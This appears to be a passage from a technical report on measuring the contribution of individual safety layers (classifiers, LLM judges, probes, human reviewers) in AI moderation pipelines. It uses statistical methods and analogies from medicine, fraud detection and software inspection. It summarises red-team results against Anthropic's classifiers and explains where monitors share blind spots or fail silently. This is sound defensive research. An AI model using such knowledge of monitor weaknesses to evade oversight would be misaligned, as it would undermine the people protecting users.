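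The kind of fault seeded can matter more than the number. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested judges on AI-written clinical notes with 202 false additions and 293 omissions. Across eight designs, detection scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for additions but only from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. A test seeded only with additions would have made the judges look reliable.

Seeds can also contain clues that real cases lack. *Browser Immune System (BIS)* (2026) tested a threat detector on six harmful web pages and two harmless ones. Each malicious script began with a comment for human readers that named the technique and stated that the script was harmless. A detector that reads comments might catch the script because the technique is named or release it because of the statement that it is harmless, and a real attacker would supply neither clue.

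Yang measured how much such a clue can help. The test actions came with written descriptions, and 126 of the 560 descriptions of dangerous actions contained a word that revealed the threat. On the set that the rules were not designed for, a DeepSeek judge let through 7 of 87 dangerous actions when it could not see the descriptions and none when it could.

Software engineers tried seeding in the 1970s. Harlan Mills proposed planting artificial defects in a program before testing and using the share found to estimate the number of real ones. Planted defects were much easier to find than real ones, according to Musa and colleagues, cited in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997). Even a small difference in catch rates has a large effect on the estimated number of misses. If the invented pipeline caught 95%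 of its seeds but 90% of real harmful inputs, dividing its 900 real catches by 0.95 would give 947 harmful inputs. The operator would expect 47 leaks when there were actually 100.

### Capture-recapture

Capture-recapture needs neither seeds nor an audit. Biologists use it to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and later catch a second sample. If a quarter of the second sample has marks, they infer that the first sample was about a quarter of the population.

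Checks A and B can play the part of the two samples. A catches 450 harmful inputs, and B catches 340 of those, or 75.6%. If B catches the same share of all harmful inputs, its total of 750 must be 75.6% of them, so there are about 993. The formula is:

estimated harmful inputs = (catches by A × catches by B) / catches by both = (450 × 750) / 340 ≈ 993

The true number is 1,000. The method uses only confirmed catches, so reviewers must first remove the false blocks. Both checks must also run on every input. In a gated pipeline, B never receives what A blocks, so the recorded overlap is zero and the formula gives no estimate.

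For B and C the formula gives (750 × 790) / 700, or about 846 harmful inputs. Since the two checks together catch 840, the operator would infer that both miss only about 6, when they actually miss 160. B catches 75% of all harmful inputs but 89% of those that C catches, because C's catches are mostly the easier ones. The formula uses 89% as B's catch rate for all harmful inputs, so its estimate of the total is too low.

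More generally, if the two checks have catch rates p₁ and p₂, and p₁₂ is the share of harmful inputs that both catch, then the estimate divided by the true number is p₁p₂ / p₁₂. This ratio is 1 when the checks are independent. When φ, the correlation between their misses, is positive, p₁₂ is larger than p₁p₂, so the estimate is too low.

The published results of Yang and Anthropic provide a test on real checks, because the number of harmful cases is known. In the table, as in the headline results, referrals to a human count as catches:

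| Pair | True total | Estimated total | Estimated joint misses | Actual joint misses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Invented A and B | 1,000 | 993 | 133 | 140 |
| Invented A and C | 1,000 | 1,016 | 126 | 110 |
| Invented B and C | 1,000 | 846 | 6 | 160 |
| Yang's rules and Opus judge | 560 | 561 | 8 | 7 |
| Yang's Haiku and Opus judges | 560 | 533 | 2 | 29 |
| Anthropic's human testers and classifier | 1,053 | 978 | 35 | 110 |

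For the two LLM judges, the estimated total is only 5% too low, but the estimated number of joint misses is 93% too low. The judges caught most of the harmful cases, and the operator already knows about those, so nearly all of the error falls on the few cases that both judges missed. The estimate works well for the rules and the Opus judge because their misses are nearly uncorrelated on Yang's data.

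An operator cannot tell from two checks' catches alone whether their misses are correlated, because that requires knowing which cases both missed. A third check can help, because its catches are a set of known harmful inputs on which to test the other two. Of the 450 inputs A catches, B catches 340, C catches 350 and both catch 300. From B's and C's catches, the formula estimates that the set contains 397 inputs, and the shortfall of 53 is a reason not to trust the estimate for B and C. Finding no shortfall would be weaker evidence in the estimate's favor, since the inputs A catches may differ from those it misses.

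### What trials in software inspection found

Software inspection is a closer parallel to a safety pipeline than wildlife counting is. Several people look for defects in the same document, and the overlap between their lists is used to estimate how many defects remain. Briand and colleagues tested several versions of this method on requirements documents that professionals at NASA had inspected. Four documents had each been inspected in two rounds, and the researchers counted them as eight because the text had changed between rounds. Since the defects were already known, they could compare the estimate from every possible team of a given size with the true number.

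The typical estimate was too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no version was accurate enough to use, and even the best one for three inspectors had a median error above 27%. With four or more, the versions that allow some defects to be harder to find than others did best, with median errors between 5% and 16%. Some of the known NASA defects were found only in later stages of development, so others may never have been found. If so, the estimates were even further below the true number.

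Two of these versions give very different answers for the invented pipeline. The simplest jackknife estimate multiplies the number of inputs that only one check caught by (*k* − 1)/*k*, where *k* is the number of checks, and adds the result to the total caught. With 110 such inputs and three checks, it gives 973 harmful inputs, or 73 leaks. A method by Anne Chao instead adds 110 squared divided by twice the number of inputs that exactly two checks caught, which gives 912 harmful inputs, or 12 leaks. You can't tell from the catches which estimate is closer to the true number of leaks, 100.

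The errors Briand and colleagues report are shares of all defects, so even errors of 5% to 16% would be too large for a good safety pipeline. If a pipeline catches 90% of harmful inputs, underestimating the total by 5% halves the estimated number of leaks, and underestimating it by 10% reduces that number to zero.

Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam tried to correct the bias in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*. They sorted defects into groups and applied a correction based on earlier inspections, which improved the estimates. But *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* (2000) found theoretical limits to adjusting an estimate by its past errors, and its data confirmed them. For a safety team, a correction learned from last year's attacks may also be wrong once attackers change their methods. If the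 team has reason to think that its layers tend to miss the same cases, it can still treat the estimate as a rough minimum. A high estimate is then a reason to look for leaks, though the layers may have missed many cases even when the estimate is low.

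## Testing layers in live use

A fixed test set uses the same inputs whichever layers are on, so it leaves out how people and software react to a layer. After a false block, a user may reword a harmless request or give up. An attacker may retry until something works. An agent that cannot run one command may reach the same goal with another. A human reviewer who knows that another check follows may read less carefully. These reactions change what the remaining layers receive and how well they work, and an operator can measure them only while the pipeline is in use.

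An advertising experiment at eBay shows how much the result of a live test can differ from a count. eBay paid search engines for ads that led to its site, and credited an ad with any purchase a user made within 24 hours of clicking on it. Like a first-catch count, this rule gave credit even if the same result would have followed anyway. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2014) report in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* that eBay stopped its Google ads for 60 days in 68 of 210 US regions, except on searches that included its own name. Sales credited to ads in those regions fell by more than 72%, but comparison with the other 142 regions showed that the ads had added only about 0.66% to total sales, too little to distinguish from zero.

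The estimated return on the ads therefore depended on the method. It was 4,173% in a regression of revenue on ad spending, or 1,632% after allowing for differences between regions and dates. In the experiment it was −63%, with a 95% interval from −124% to −3%. On the public figures that Blake and colleagues used, eBay got back about 37 cents in revenue for each dollar spent.

Even within the experiment, the conclusion depended on the choice of outcome. About 58% of the lost ad clicks did not reappear as other clicks, so someone who measured only clicks would have concluded that the ads worked. The equivalent mistake in a safety trial would be to measure flags or blocks instead of harm.

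A live test also needs a comparison group measured at the same time. When eBay stopped paying for ads on searches for its own name on Microsoft's search engine, clicks fell by 5.6% compared with the weeks before. Blake and colleagues used traffic from other search engines to adjust for the season and found a loss of about 0.5%. An operator who switches off a layer and compares this month's leaks with last month's could make a similar error if the number of attacks has changed.

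The ads had a small effect on average, but they did increase purchases by new users and by people who had bought only once or twice in the previous year. Frequent buyers, who would have bought anyway, accounted for most of the advertising cost. Similarly, a safety layer with little effect on average may matter a great deal for one group of users or one kind of attack.

### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, a layer runs on live traffic and the operator records its verdicts without acting on them. Suppose the invented pipeline has only A and C, and the operator is considering adding B. Testing B in shadow mode takes four steps.

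1. Send B a copy of every input, and let A and C decide what happens, as before.
2. Record all three verdicts under the same identifier.
3. Have reviewers label the inputs that only B flagged.
4. Count the harmful and harmless ones separately.

On the example's traffic, the reviewers would label B's 10 unique catches and its 850 extra false blocks, 860 inputs in total. No input gets through that would otherwise have been blocked.

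If B is already in use, putting it in shadow mode would remove its protection. The operator can instead leave B blocking and run A and C in shadow mode on everything B blocks. Any harmful input that neither of them flags is one of B's unique catches. This takes extra computing but causes no extra leaks.

Shadow mode doesn't show how people react to being blocked. If only B would stop certain harmful requests, and half the people who sent them reworded them and got through, B would prevent 5 leaks per 1,000 harmful inputs instead of 10. If attackers gave up after a first block, B could prevent many more than 10, including later attempts that no check would have caught. Shadow mode can also flag a conversation several times when a real block would have ended it at the first flag, so the operator should count only the first flag in each conversation. Shadow mode can't measure a preventive layer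 such as a warning, because a warning that nobody sees has no effect.

### Skipping one layer at random

Random bypass includes these reactions, because some users really do go without the layer. To test B this way, the operator would:

1. Assign accounts at random to keep B or skip it.
2. Leave the other layers on for everyone. If B normally routes cases to another layer, decide beforehand where those cases go.
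3. Look for harm in both groups with the same audits, and hide from the auditors which group each case came from.
4. Compare the amount of harm in the two groups.

Assigning accounts is safer than assigning individual inputs. If each input had a 5% chance of skipping B, an attacker who sent the same request 20 times would have a 64% chance of avoiding B at least once. An attacker with many accounts could still repeat the request across them, so the operator should keep the test secret and try to put linked accounts in the same group.

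The main difficulty is the number of cases the test needs. For two groups of equal size, the number of harmful inputs in each is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the leak rates with and without the layer. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The example pipeline leaks 10% of harmful inputs with B and 11% without it, so the bracket is 0.090 + 0.0979 = 0.1879. Multiplying by 7.85 and dividing by 0.01² gives about 14,700 harmful inputs in each group. At the example's mix of traffic, the two groups together would need about 3 million inputs, and skipping B would cause about 147 extra leaks.

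A shadow run on the same 29,500 harmful inputs would find about 295 unique catches. The 95% interval for B's contribution would be about 0.89 to 1.11 percentage points, compared with 0.3 to 1.7 for the bypass test. The shadow run is more precise because it compares outcomes with and without B on the same inputs, as paired runs on a fixed test set do. It also gives a useful first estimate much sooner, since the first 1,000 harmful inputs would contain about ten unique catches.

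The operator could reduce the number of extra leaks by letting fewer accounts skip B, but the test would take longer:

| Share of harmful inputs that skip B | Harmful inputs that skip B | Harmful inputs in total | Extra leaks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Half | 14,700 | 29,500 | 147 |
| One in twenty | 8,100 | 161,000 | 81 |

These numbers are optimistic because they are calculated as if inputs from the same account were independent and the operator discovered every leak. If each account sent ten harmful inputs and the correlation between their outcomes was 0.1, the test would need 1.9 times as many harmful inputs, or about 28,000 in each group. If audits and complaints revealed only one leak in ten, the observed leak rates would be 1% and 1.1%, and each group would need about 163,000 harmful inputs.

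Random bypass is therefore a poor way to measure a few unique catches, but it can detect a large change in how people behave when they aren't blocked. If attackers who skipped B became so persistent that leaks rose from 10% to 15%, about 680 harmful inputs in each group would be enough to detect the increase. The operator can also run B in shadow mode for the accounts that skip it. If the shadow verdicts predict a difference of one percentage point but the groups differ by five, most of the effect probably comes from how people react to being blocked.

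### Releasing some of what the pipeline blocked

A blocked case has no outcome, which is a problem when only the outcome would show whether the case was harmful. Stripe, a payments company, scores each payment for fraud and blocks those with high scores. It usually learns that a payment was fraudulent when the cardholder disputes it, but cardholders don't dispute blocked payments. Manapat's talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* describes how Stripe estimates the missing outcomes by letting through a small random share of the payments it would otherwise block.

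In his example, the model scores a million payments and would block the 100,000 that score above 50. The company releases 5% of those, and 4,000 of the 5,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each released payment represents 20 that scored above 50, so about 80,000 of the 100,000 were fraudulent. Another 10,000 frauds scored below 50 and went through. The model therefore identifies about 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%.

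Releasing payments at the same rate whatever their score wastes money on those that are almost certainly fraudulent. Stripe releases more payments near the threshold, where the model is least certain, and very few with the highest scores. The analyst then weights each released payment by the inverse of its chance of release, as Pinterest does with its samples. The analyst can also use the weighted records to evaluate a new threshold, or any number of new models, without another experiment.

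The weights can make the estimates unstable. A payment with a 1 in 10,000 chance of release counts as 10,000 payments, and Stripe's early estimates jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the 90-day window. Fraudsters also try the same card repeatedly, so their attempts are not independent. Manapat recommends releasing or blocking all the attempts in one checkout session together. The results also take time, because disputes can arrive two months after the payment.

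A release overrides every layer at once, so it lets through far more harm than skipping a single layer:

| Test in the invented pipeline | Extra leaks per 1,000 harmful inputs |
|---|---:|
| B keeps blocking, and A and C run in shadow mode on what it blocks | 0 |
| 5% of harmful inputs skip B | 0.5 |
| The operator releases 5% of everything the pipeline blocks | 45 |

Safety teams need to release blocked traffic less often than Stripe does, because a reviewer can often tell from a blocked prompt whether it was harmful, whereas a fraudulent payment may look just like an honest one. Releases are more useful when the operator wants to know what the rest of the system would have done, as with the image guardrail that mostly blocked attacks Qwen would have refused anyway. To learn this from live traffic, the operator could pass a random share of blocked prompts to the model and withhold its answers.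 For an agent, the operator could run the blocked command on a disposable copy of the system.

Real releases are therefore suitable only for minor, reversible harms such as spam. Even then, the operator should limit the total loss in advance. Manapat gives the example of a risk team that allows $10,000 of deliberate fraud losses a month.

### A trial with harm as the outcome

Breast cancer screening has had a full-scale trial of replacing one check with another. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. Many countries are short of breast radiologists, so the Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI software could replace much of the second reading.

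The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists saw the score, and the software marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or more. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. A computer assigned each woman to a group after the radiographer had taken the images, so neither the woman nor the radiographer knew which group she was in, but the radiologists did.

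Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported the number of readings and the cancers found at screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, added the cancers that screening had missed:

| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
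|---|---:|---:|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening caught 76 more cancers in the AI group, with 44% fewer readings. But screening also finds some cancers that would never have caused harm, so catching more doesn't necessarily reduce harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening. These are the closest equivalent to leaks, and they tend to be more dangerous than cancers found at screening.

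The AI group had 0.88 times the rate of interval cancers in the comparison group, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers, so the AI arrangement passed, with the top of the interval just below this limit. The result is good evidence against a large increase in missed cancers but does not establish a decrease. The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant, but sensitivity is the share of known cancers that screening found, so finding more harmless cancers would also raise it.

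The trial cannot measure the second radiologist's contribution separately. Radiologists in the AI group skipped most second readings, but they also had a risk score and marks on the images. Separating these effects would take more groups, and the trial was already very large. Lång and colleagues calculated that it needed 100,000 women for 80% power, because fewer than 2 in 1,000 have an interval cancer.

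Radiologists in the AI group knew when they were the only reader, and may have responded by taking more care or relying more on the software. The interval cancer rate reflects any such change, which replaying old readings would have missed.

### Harms too severe to let through

The MASAI researchers limited the risk to participants. The invitation to screening told women about the trial, and they could opt out. The researchers also planned a safety analysis after 80,000 women had enrolled, which required screening in the AI group to detect more than 3 cancers per 1,000 women. It detected 6.1, so the trial continued.

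Tests of AI safety layers often cannot offer the same protection, because the people at risk may not be users. Someone who loses money to a phishing email written by an AI system had no chance to opt out of the test. So when a single leak could kill someone, help someone build a weapon or spread images of child abuse, an operator should not skip a working layer or release blocked cases just to estimate the layer's contribution more precisely.

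Such a test would often fail for statistical reasons anyway. If a pipeline leaked 0.1% of harmful inputs with B and 0.11% without it, detecting the difference would take about 1.6 million harmful inputs in each group. For severe harms, shadow runs and seeded cases give more information at much less risk.

An operator can still randomise the introduction of a new layer. Half the accounts, chosen at random, get the layer this month and the rest get it next month, so no account loses protection it already had. If shadow results already show that the layer stops severe harm with few drawbacks, the delay is hard to defend and the operator should switch the layer on for everyone.

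### When a second check weakens the first

Adding a layer can also change how people work in the layers already there. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at US nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argued that more guards may produce less security. He gave three reasons:

- *Common-mode error*: one cause defeats several guards at once.
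- *Social shirking*: each guard does less because others are there.
- *Overcompensation*: people who feel better protected take greater risks.

Common-mode error resembles two LLM judges missing some of the same cases. The other two are changes in behaviour, so replaying recorded verdicts cannot reveal them.

Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation can show that extra guards might backfire under its assumptions, but not how often real guards behave that way. In *Security in Depth* (2009), Johnston reports that at least two dozen times while assessing security systems, he saw a manager learn of a simple attack and a cheap remedy, then decline the remedy because other layers existed. This is one person's experience, and Johnston did not measure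 whether security suffered.

Hospitals provide more direct evidence, because many require a second nurse to check a medicine before the first gives it to a patient. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), Westbrook and colleagues observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. Policy required a second check for 3,563 of those doses, and nurses completed one for 93.5% of them. Only 36 of the completed checks were independent. The other 3,296 were "primed", meaning that the first nurse shared information that could influence the second.

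Where policy required a check, double-checking made no clear difference to errors. The odds ratio was 0.89, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.21, so double-checking could still reduce the odds of an error by about a third. Only 231 of these doses had no check or an incomplete one, which left few cases for comparison. Each double-check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses. The results cast doubt on primed checks, but there were too few independent checks to conclude much about them.

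Errors were less likely when nurses chose to double-check a dose that policy did not cover (odds ratio 0.71, interval 0.54 to 0.95). A nurse who decides to check a dose may pay more attention to it than one who is following a rule. But the nurses who asked for checks may have been more careful in general, or may have picked doses that were more likely to go wrong. The study was observational, so it cannot separate these explanations. Sagan's argument predicts that the first nurse will be less careful because a second will follow, but the study does not show this either.

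Other research on double-checking is mixed. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found 13 studies, three of them randomised, including one in a simulated setting. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a review that found too little evidence that double-checking reduces errors, partly because most comparisons did not establish whether the checks were independent. The paper's own data linked double-checking to a 30% lower risk of omitted doses. *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, a hospital audit, found that errors were less likely to be harmful when staff had double-checked.

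Poor checking could explain some of the disappointing results. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation exercise, hospital staff carried out a median of one of the seven items in a double-check. A log that recorded only whether a second person had signed would not show this.

Evidence from mammography suggests that an extra check can help when it is independent. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, AI software acted as a third reader, and the radiologists could not see its results. A high score sent a mammogram to a joint review even if neither radiologist had flagged it. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, this arrangement performed better than conventional reading. In the MASAI comparison group, by contrast, the second radiologist could see the first one's assessment, so many of the readings that MASAI's AI arrangement removed may not have been fully independent.

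The same problem can arise in an AI safety pipeline. An LLM judge makes a primed check if it receives an earlier classifier's verdict along with the input, and so does a human reviewer whose screen shows "rated safe". The operator can test the effect by hiding the earlier verdict from a random half of reviewers.

To test for shirking, the operator needs a separate experiment that tells a random half of reviewers that another check will follow theirs. The operator can then compare the share of planted harmful cases that each group stops. This puts no one at risk as long as the operator intercepts every planted case before it takes effect. If reviewers stopped 80% of planted cases when they believed they were the last check and 70% when they knew another would follow, about 290 cases in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

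## Deciding whether a layer is worth its cost

A layer is worth keeping if the harm it prevents outweighs its false blocks, delay, computing and labour. For a layer that adds *u* catches and *f* false blocks to the layers around it, the rule is:

keep the layer if *u* × *L* > *f* × *F* + *K*

*L* is the harm from one leak, *F* is the harm from one false block, and *K* is everything else the layer costs on the same traffic. If *K* is small, the operator doesn't have to price either kind of mistake, only to judge how many false blocks are as bad as one leak. The layer passes if that number is larger than *f*/*u*. In the original invented pipeline, which blocks on any flag, the figures are:

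| Check | Other checks on | Extra catches | Extra false blocks | False blocks per extra catch |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | B and C | 60 | 40 | 0.67 |
| C | A and B | 40 | 150 | 3.75 |
| B | A and C | 10 | 850 | 85 |
| C | A | 440 | 150–210 | 0.34–0.48 |
| B | A | 410 | 850–910 | 2.1–2.2 |

B is worth keeping alongside A and C only if a leak is at least 85 times as bad as a false block. The last two rows show what happens to B or C when the other is removed. They contain ranges because 60 harmless inputs set off two or more checks, and the example doesn't specify which checks those are.

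Suppose the operator thinks a leak is three times as bad as a false block. In the first three rows, both B and C fail the test, but once B is removed, C adds 440 catches instead of 40 and passes easily. The operator should therefore remove the worst layer first and measure again before removing another. With only three checks, the operator can also compare every combination. If each leak counts as three false blocks, the total is equivalent to 580 false blocks for A and C together, 1,400 for all three checks, and at least 1,690 for A alone.

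### The mix of traffic and the exchange rate

The last column of the table depends on how common harmful inputs are. B alone flags 1% of harmful inputs and 0.85% of harmless ones, which gives 85 false blocks per extra catch when there are 100 harmless inputs for each harmful one. If harmful inputs were ten times rarer, there would be 850 false blocks per extra catch. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each, there would be 0.85, and B would look well worth adding. The operator should measure the two rates on a test set and apply them to the mix of harmful and harmless inputs in live traffic.

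An unbalanced test can hide a very high false alarm rate. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* reports that GuardChain's GPU model caught 97.5% of attacks in a test with 3,196 attacks from unfamiliar sources and only 100 harmless prompts, and that 98.7% of its flags were correct. These figures imply that the model wrongly flagged about 41 of the 100 harmless prompts. Ordinary users might see fewer mistakes, since all 100 prompts came from one benchmark and the model did much better on a more balanced test. A test with so few harmless prompts is a poor basis for estimating the false alarm rate.

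In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind compared classifiers that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose thresholds that minimised a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 on false alarms in ordinary traffic, 5 on missed attacks and 2 on false alarms for harmless security questions that resemble attacks.

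These weights apply to rates, so how bad one missed attack is relative to one false alarm depends on how much of the traffic is harmful. In the invented pipeline, one percentage point of false alarms is 1,000 inputs, and ten points of missed attacks is 100 inputs. Under these weights the two are equally bad, so one missed attack is as bad as ten false alarms. If only one input in 10,000 were harmful, the same weights would make one missed attack as bad as about 1,000 false alarms.

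Kramár and colleagues first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the miss rates were extremely high. For the probe they selected, the change cut missed short attacks from 16.7% to 8.6% and raised false alarms in ordinary traffic from 0.2% to 0.7%. It also moved Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as an LLM judge, from eighth place to first among the classifiers, even though its verdicts were the same under both sets of weights. An operator who sets the weights after seeing the results can therefore decide which classifier ranks first, perhaps without meaning to.

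Giving every false block the same value also hides which users are blocked most often. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) describes a classifier that, without training for the task, wrongly flagged 85 of 238 legitimate legal and compliance questions containing alarming keywords. A lawyer who has a third of their questions blocked may stop using the service, even if the average user never notices the layer.

### Delay, computing and labour

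When checks run in sequence, their delays add up. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) gives the total delay as the time for the prompt filter, the model and the response filter, plus two network trips. It cites measurements of 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn for different guard models. Two checks that read the same prompt can run at the same time, in which case only the slower one adds delay.

A faster check can be more accurate than a slower one. *RealGuard* (2026) compares a guard model that writes out its reasoning with one that reasons in its internal activations. The model that reasons internally scored slightly higher at classifying requests and took 57 milliseconds instead of 792.

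For agents, false blocks can do more harm than delay. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), an agent completed 61.9% of safe tasks unguarded but 45.2% when a guardrail called EMBGuard checked its plans, because EMBGuard raised false alarms on 26.8% of those tasks. Also giving EMBGuard the agent's camera image lowered false alarms to 18.1% and raised completion to 50.7%, but it made the signs of danger less prominent, so more attacks got through. The slowest guardrail, RoboSafe, made the agent take about 20 times as long.

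By a rough estimate, almost all of B's cost comes from reviewing blocked inputs and losing goodwill. GuardChain's CPU classifier costs about $2.77 per million prompts to run, and at that price B costs 28 cents to run on the example's 101,000 inputs. B also blocks 860 more inputs. If a reviewer paid $30 an hour spends three minutes on each, the labour costs $1,290. If each false block costs another $1 in lost goodwill, B costs about $2,140 in total, or $214 per extra catch. Computing would matter more for a large LLM judge.

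GuardChain's rules are a layer that saves money but may not be worth having. Putting them in front of the CPU classifier cut the average time per prompt from 49.4 to 32.4 milliseconds, which saves about 95 cents per million prompts. It also lowered the pipeline's F1, a score that combines the catch rate with the share of flags that are correct, from 0.968 to 0.909. That is roughly 400 more mistakes on the test set of 5,924 prompts.

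### Retuning the other layers

In the invented example, leave-one-out ablation compares the full pipeline, which makes 1,100 false blocks, with A and C alone, which make 250. B's 10 extra catches come partly from allowing 850 more false blocks, and A or C might have caught more than 10 with the same allowance. A fairer comparison has three steps.

1. Remove B.
2. On a separate set of labelled cases, lower C's threshold until A and C together cause 1,100 false blocks per 100,000 harmless inputs.
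3. Run both pipelines on the test set and compare their leaks.

Without B, 110 harmful inputs leak. If the lower threshold lets C catch 30 of them, A and C leak 80, and the operator is better off without B at any exchange rate. If C catches only 4, they leak 106, and B's contribution falls from 10 catches to 6. The threshold needs a separate tuning set because one chosen on the test cases will look better than it is. The operator should tune the full pipeline just as carefully, or the comparison will favour the smaller one.

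In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To hold false blocks constant, they set each classifier, and each combination, to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They then measured how many attacks got through in about 7,000 exchanges written by red-teamers, people who try to break the safeguards.

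A probe combined with a small separate classifier let through fewer attacks than either did alone. Adding an even smaller separate classifier instead of the probe helped much less. The two separate classifiers' scores were also more closely correlated with each other than with the probe's, which suggests the probe adds more because it makes different mistakes.

Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each combination on the test set, which favours the combinations. Equal weights did almost as well when combining the probe and small classifier, though. They also found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests, even with refusals on WildChat held at 0.1%. Retuning to the same overall refusal rate can therefore move false blocks from one group of users to another.

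### Four versions of Anthropic's classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues also report compute use, refusals and robustness for four complete systems. The first uses one classifier for prompts and another for responses. The second uses a single "exchange" classifier that reads the response together with the prompt, which makes coded language easier to recognise. The third screens all traffic with a lower-compute classifier and sends about 10% to a stronger one. The fourth screens all traffic with a probe, sends about 5.5% to a separate classifier, and combines the two scores.

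Red-teamers looked for a single strategy that would get answers to eight dangerous questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted a strategy as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Production queries refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
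| Prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The evidence on computing is the strongest. In the third system, the first stage uses about a third as much computing as the second, so running the first stage on all traffic and the second on 10% of it uses about 43% as much as running the second on all traffic. The rest of the reduction came from newer models and faster software, and an updated second-stage classifier alone cut computing to a third. The fourth system saves more because a probe reuses calculations the protected model has already made. By the paper's estimate for one open model, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

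Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the original system required 23.7% extra computing and the newest requires about 1%. It also reports an 87% fall in refusals of harmless queries, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which measured the increase in refusals on 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 more refusals. The rebuilt version of that system in the table refused 0.073% of production queries, and the fall from 0.073% to 0.05% is about a third. The rates in the table also include any harmful queries that the classifiers rightly refused.

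The evidence on robustness is weaker. If the first and last systems were equally vulnerable and each query were an independent attempt, a split at least as favourable to the last one would occur about 15% of the time. The systems also protected different models, and Cunningham and colleagues changed the rewards and half the questions before testing the last two systems. Experts outside the reward programme found strategies that broke the third system on all the questions, though this took considerable effort and automated tools. The results support a large reduction in computing with no clear loss of protection, but they don't establish that protection improved.

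At face value, the fourth system uses an eighth as much computing as the third and refuses 140 more queries per million. The difference in robustness, five vulnerabilities against one, is too uncertain to settle the choice, so an operator would mainly weigh the computing saved against the extra refusals.

Using a strong layer more often can make a pipeline less accurate. Kramár and colleagues sent Gemini 2.5 Flash only the queries that their probe could not classify confidently. At its best setting, this combination had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, and sending Flash more queries raised the error. The confidence intervals mostly overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy. Anthropic reported a similar saving on its Alignment Science Blog, where a monitor that added one model layer's worth of computation slightly outperformed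 a separate classifier that increased computation by about 25%. Anthropic advises testing with attackers who adapt before relying on that result.

### The value of a backup

B has few unique catches because C catches most of what B does, but that is true only while C is working. Suppose C is out of service 5% of the time and the pipeline continues without it. B adds 10 catches when C is on and 410 when C is off, so its expected contribution is:

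0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 410 = 30 catches

Each extra catch now comes with about 28 false blocks instead of 85. This assumes that outages are unrelated to attacks and that B stays up when C goes down. B is worth more if attackers notice the outages and send more requests during them, but no more than before if both checks run on the same servers and fail together.

The operator could also turn B on only when C fails. B would then add about 20 catches, two thirds of what it would add if it were always on, and cause only about 45 false blocks. Holding all traffic until C returns would prevent more leaks, but it would block every user.

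A standby layer helps only if someone notices that the layer it backs up has failed. During development and red-teaming, Cunningham and colleagues found that software faults could act as jailbreaks, and they warn that even a perfect classifier is useless if the system around it is misconfigured. In BARBICAN, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş studied a classifier that had run with a faulty tokenizer throughout a recorded evaluation. An always-on layer protects against such silent failures, but with a standby layer, operators must regularly plant test cases to learn when it should take over.

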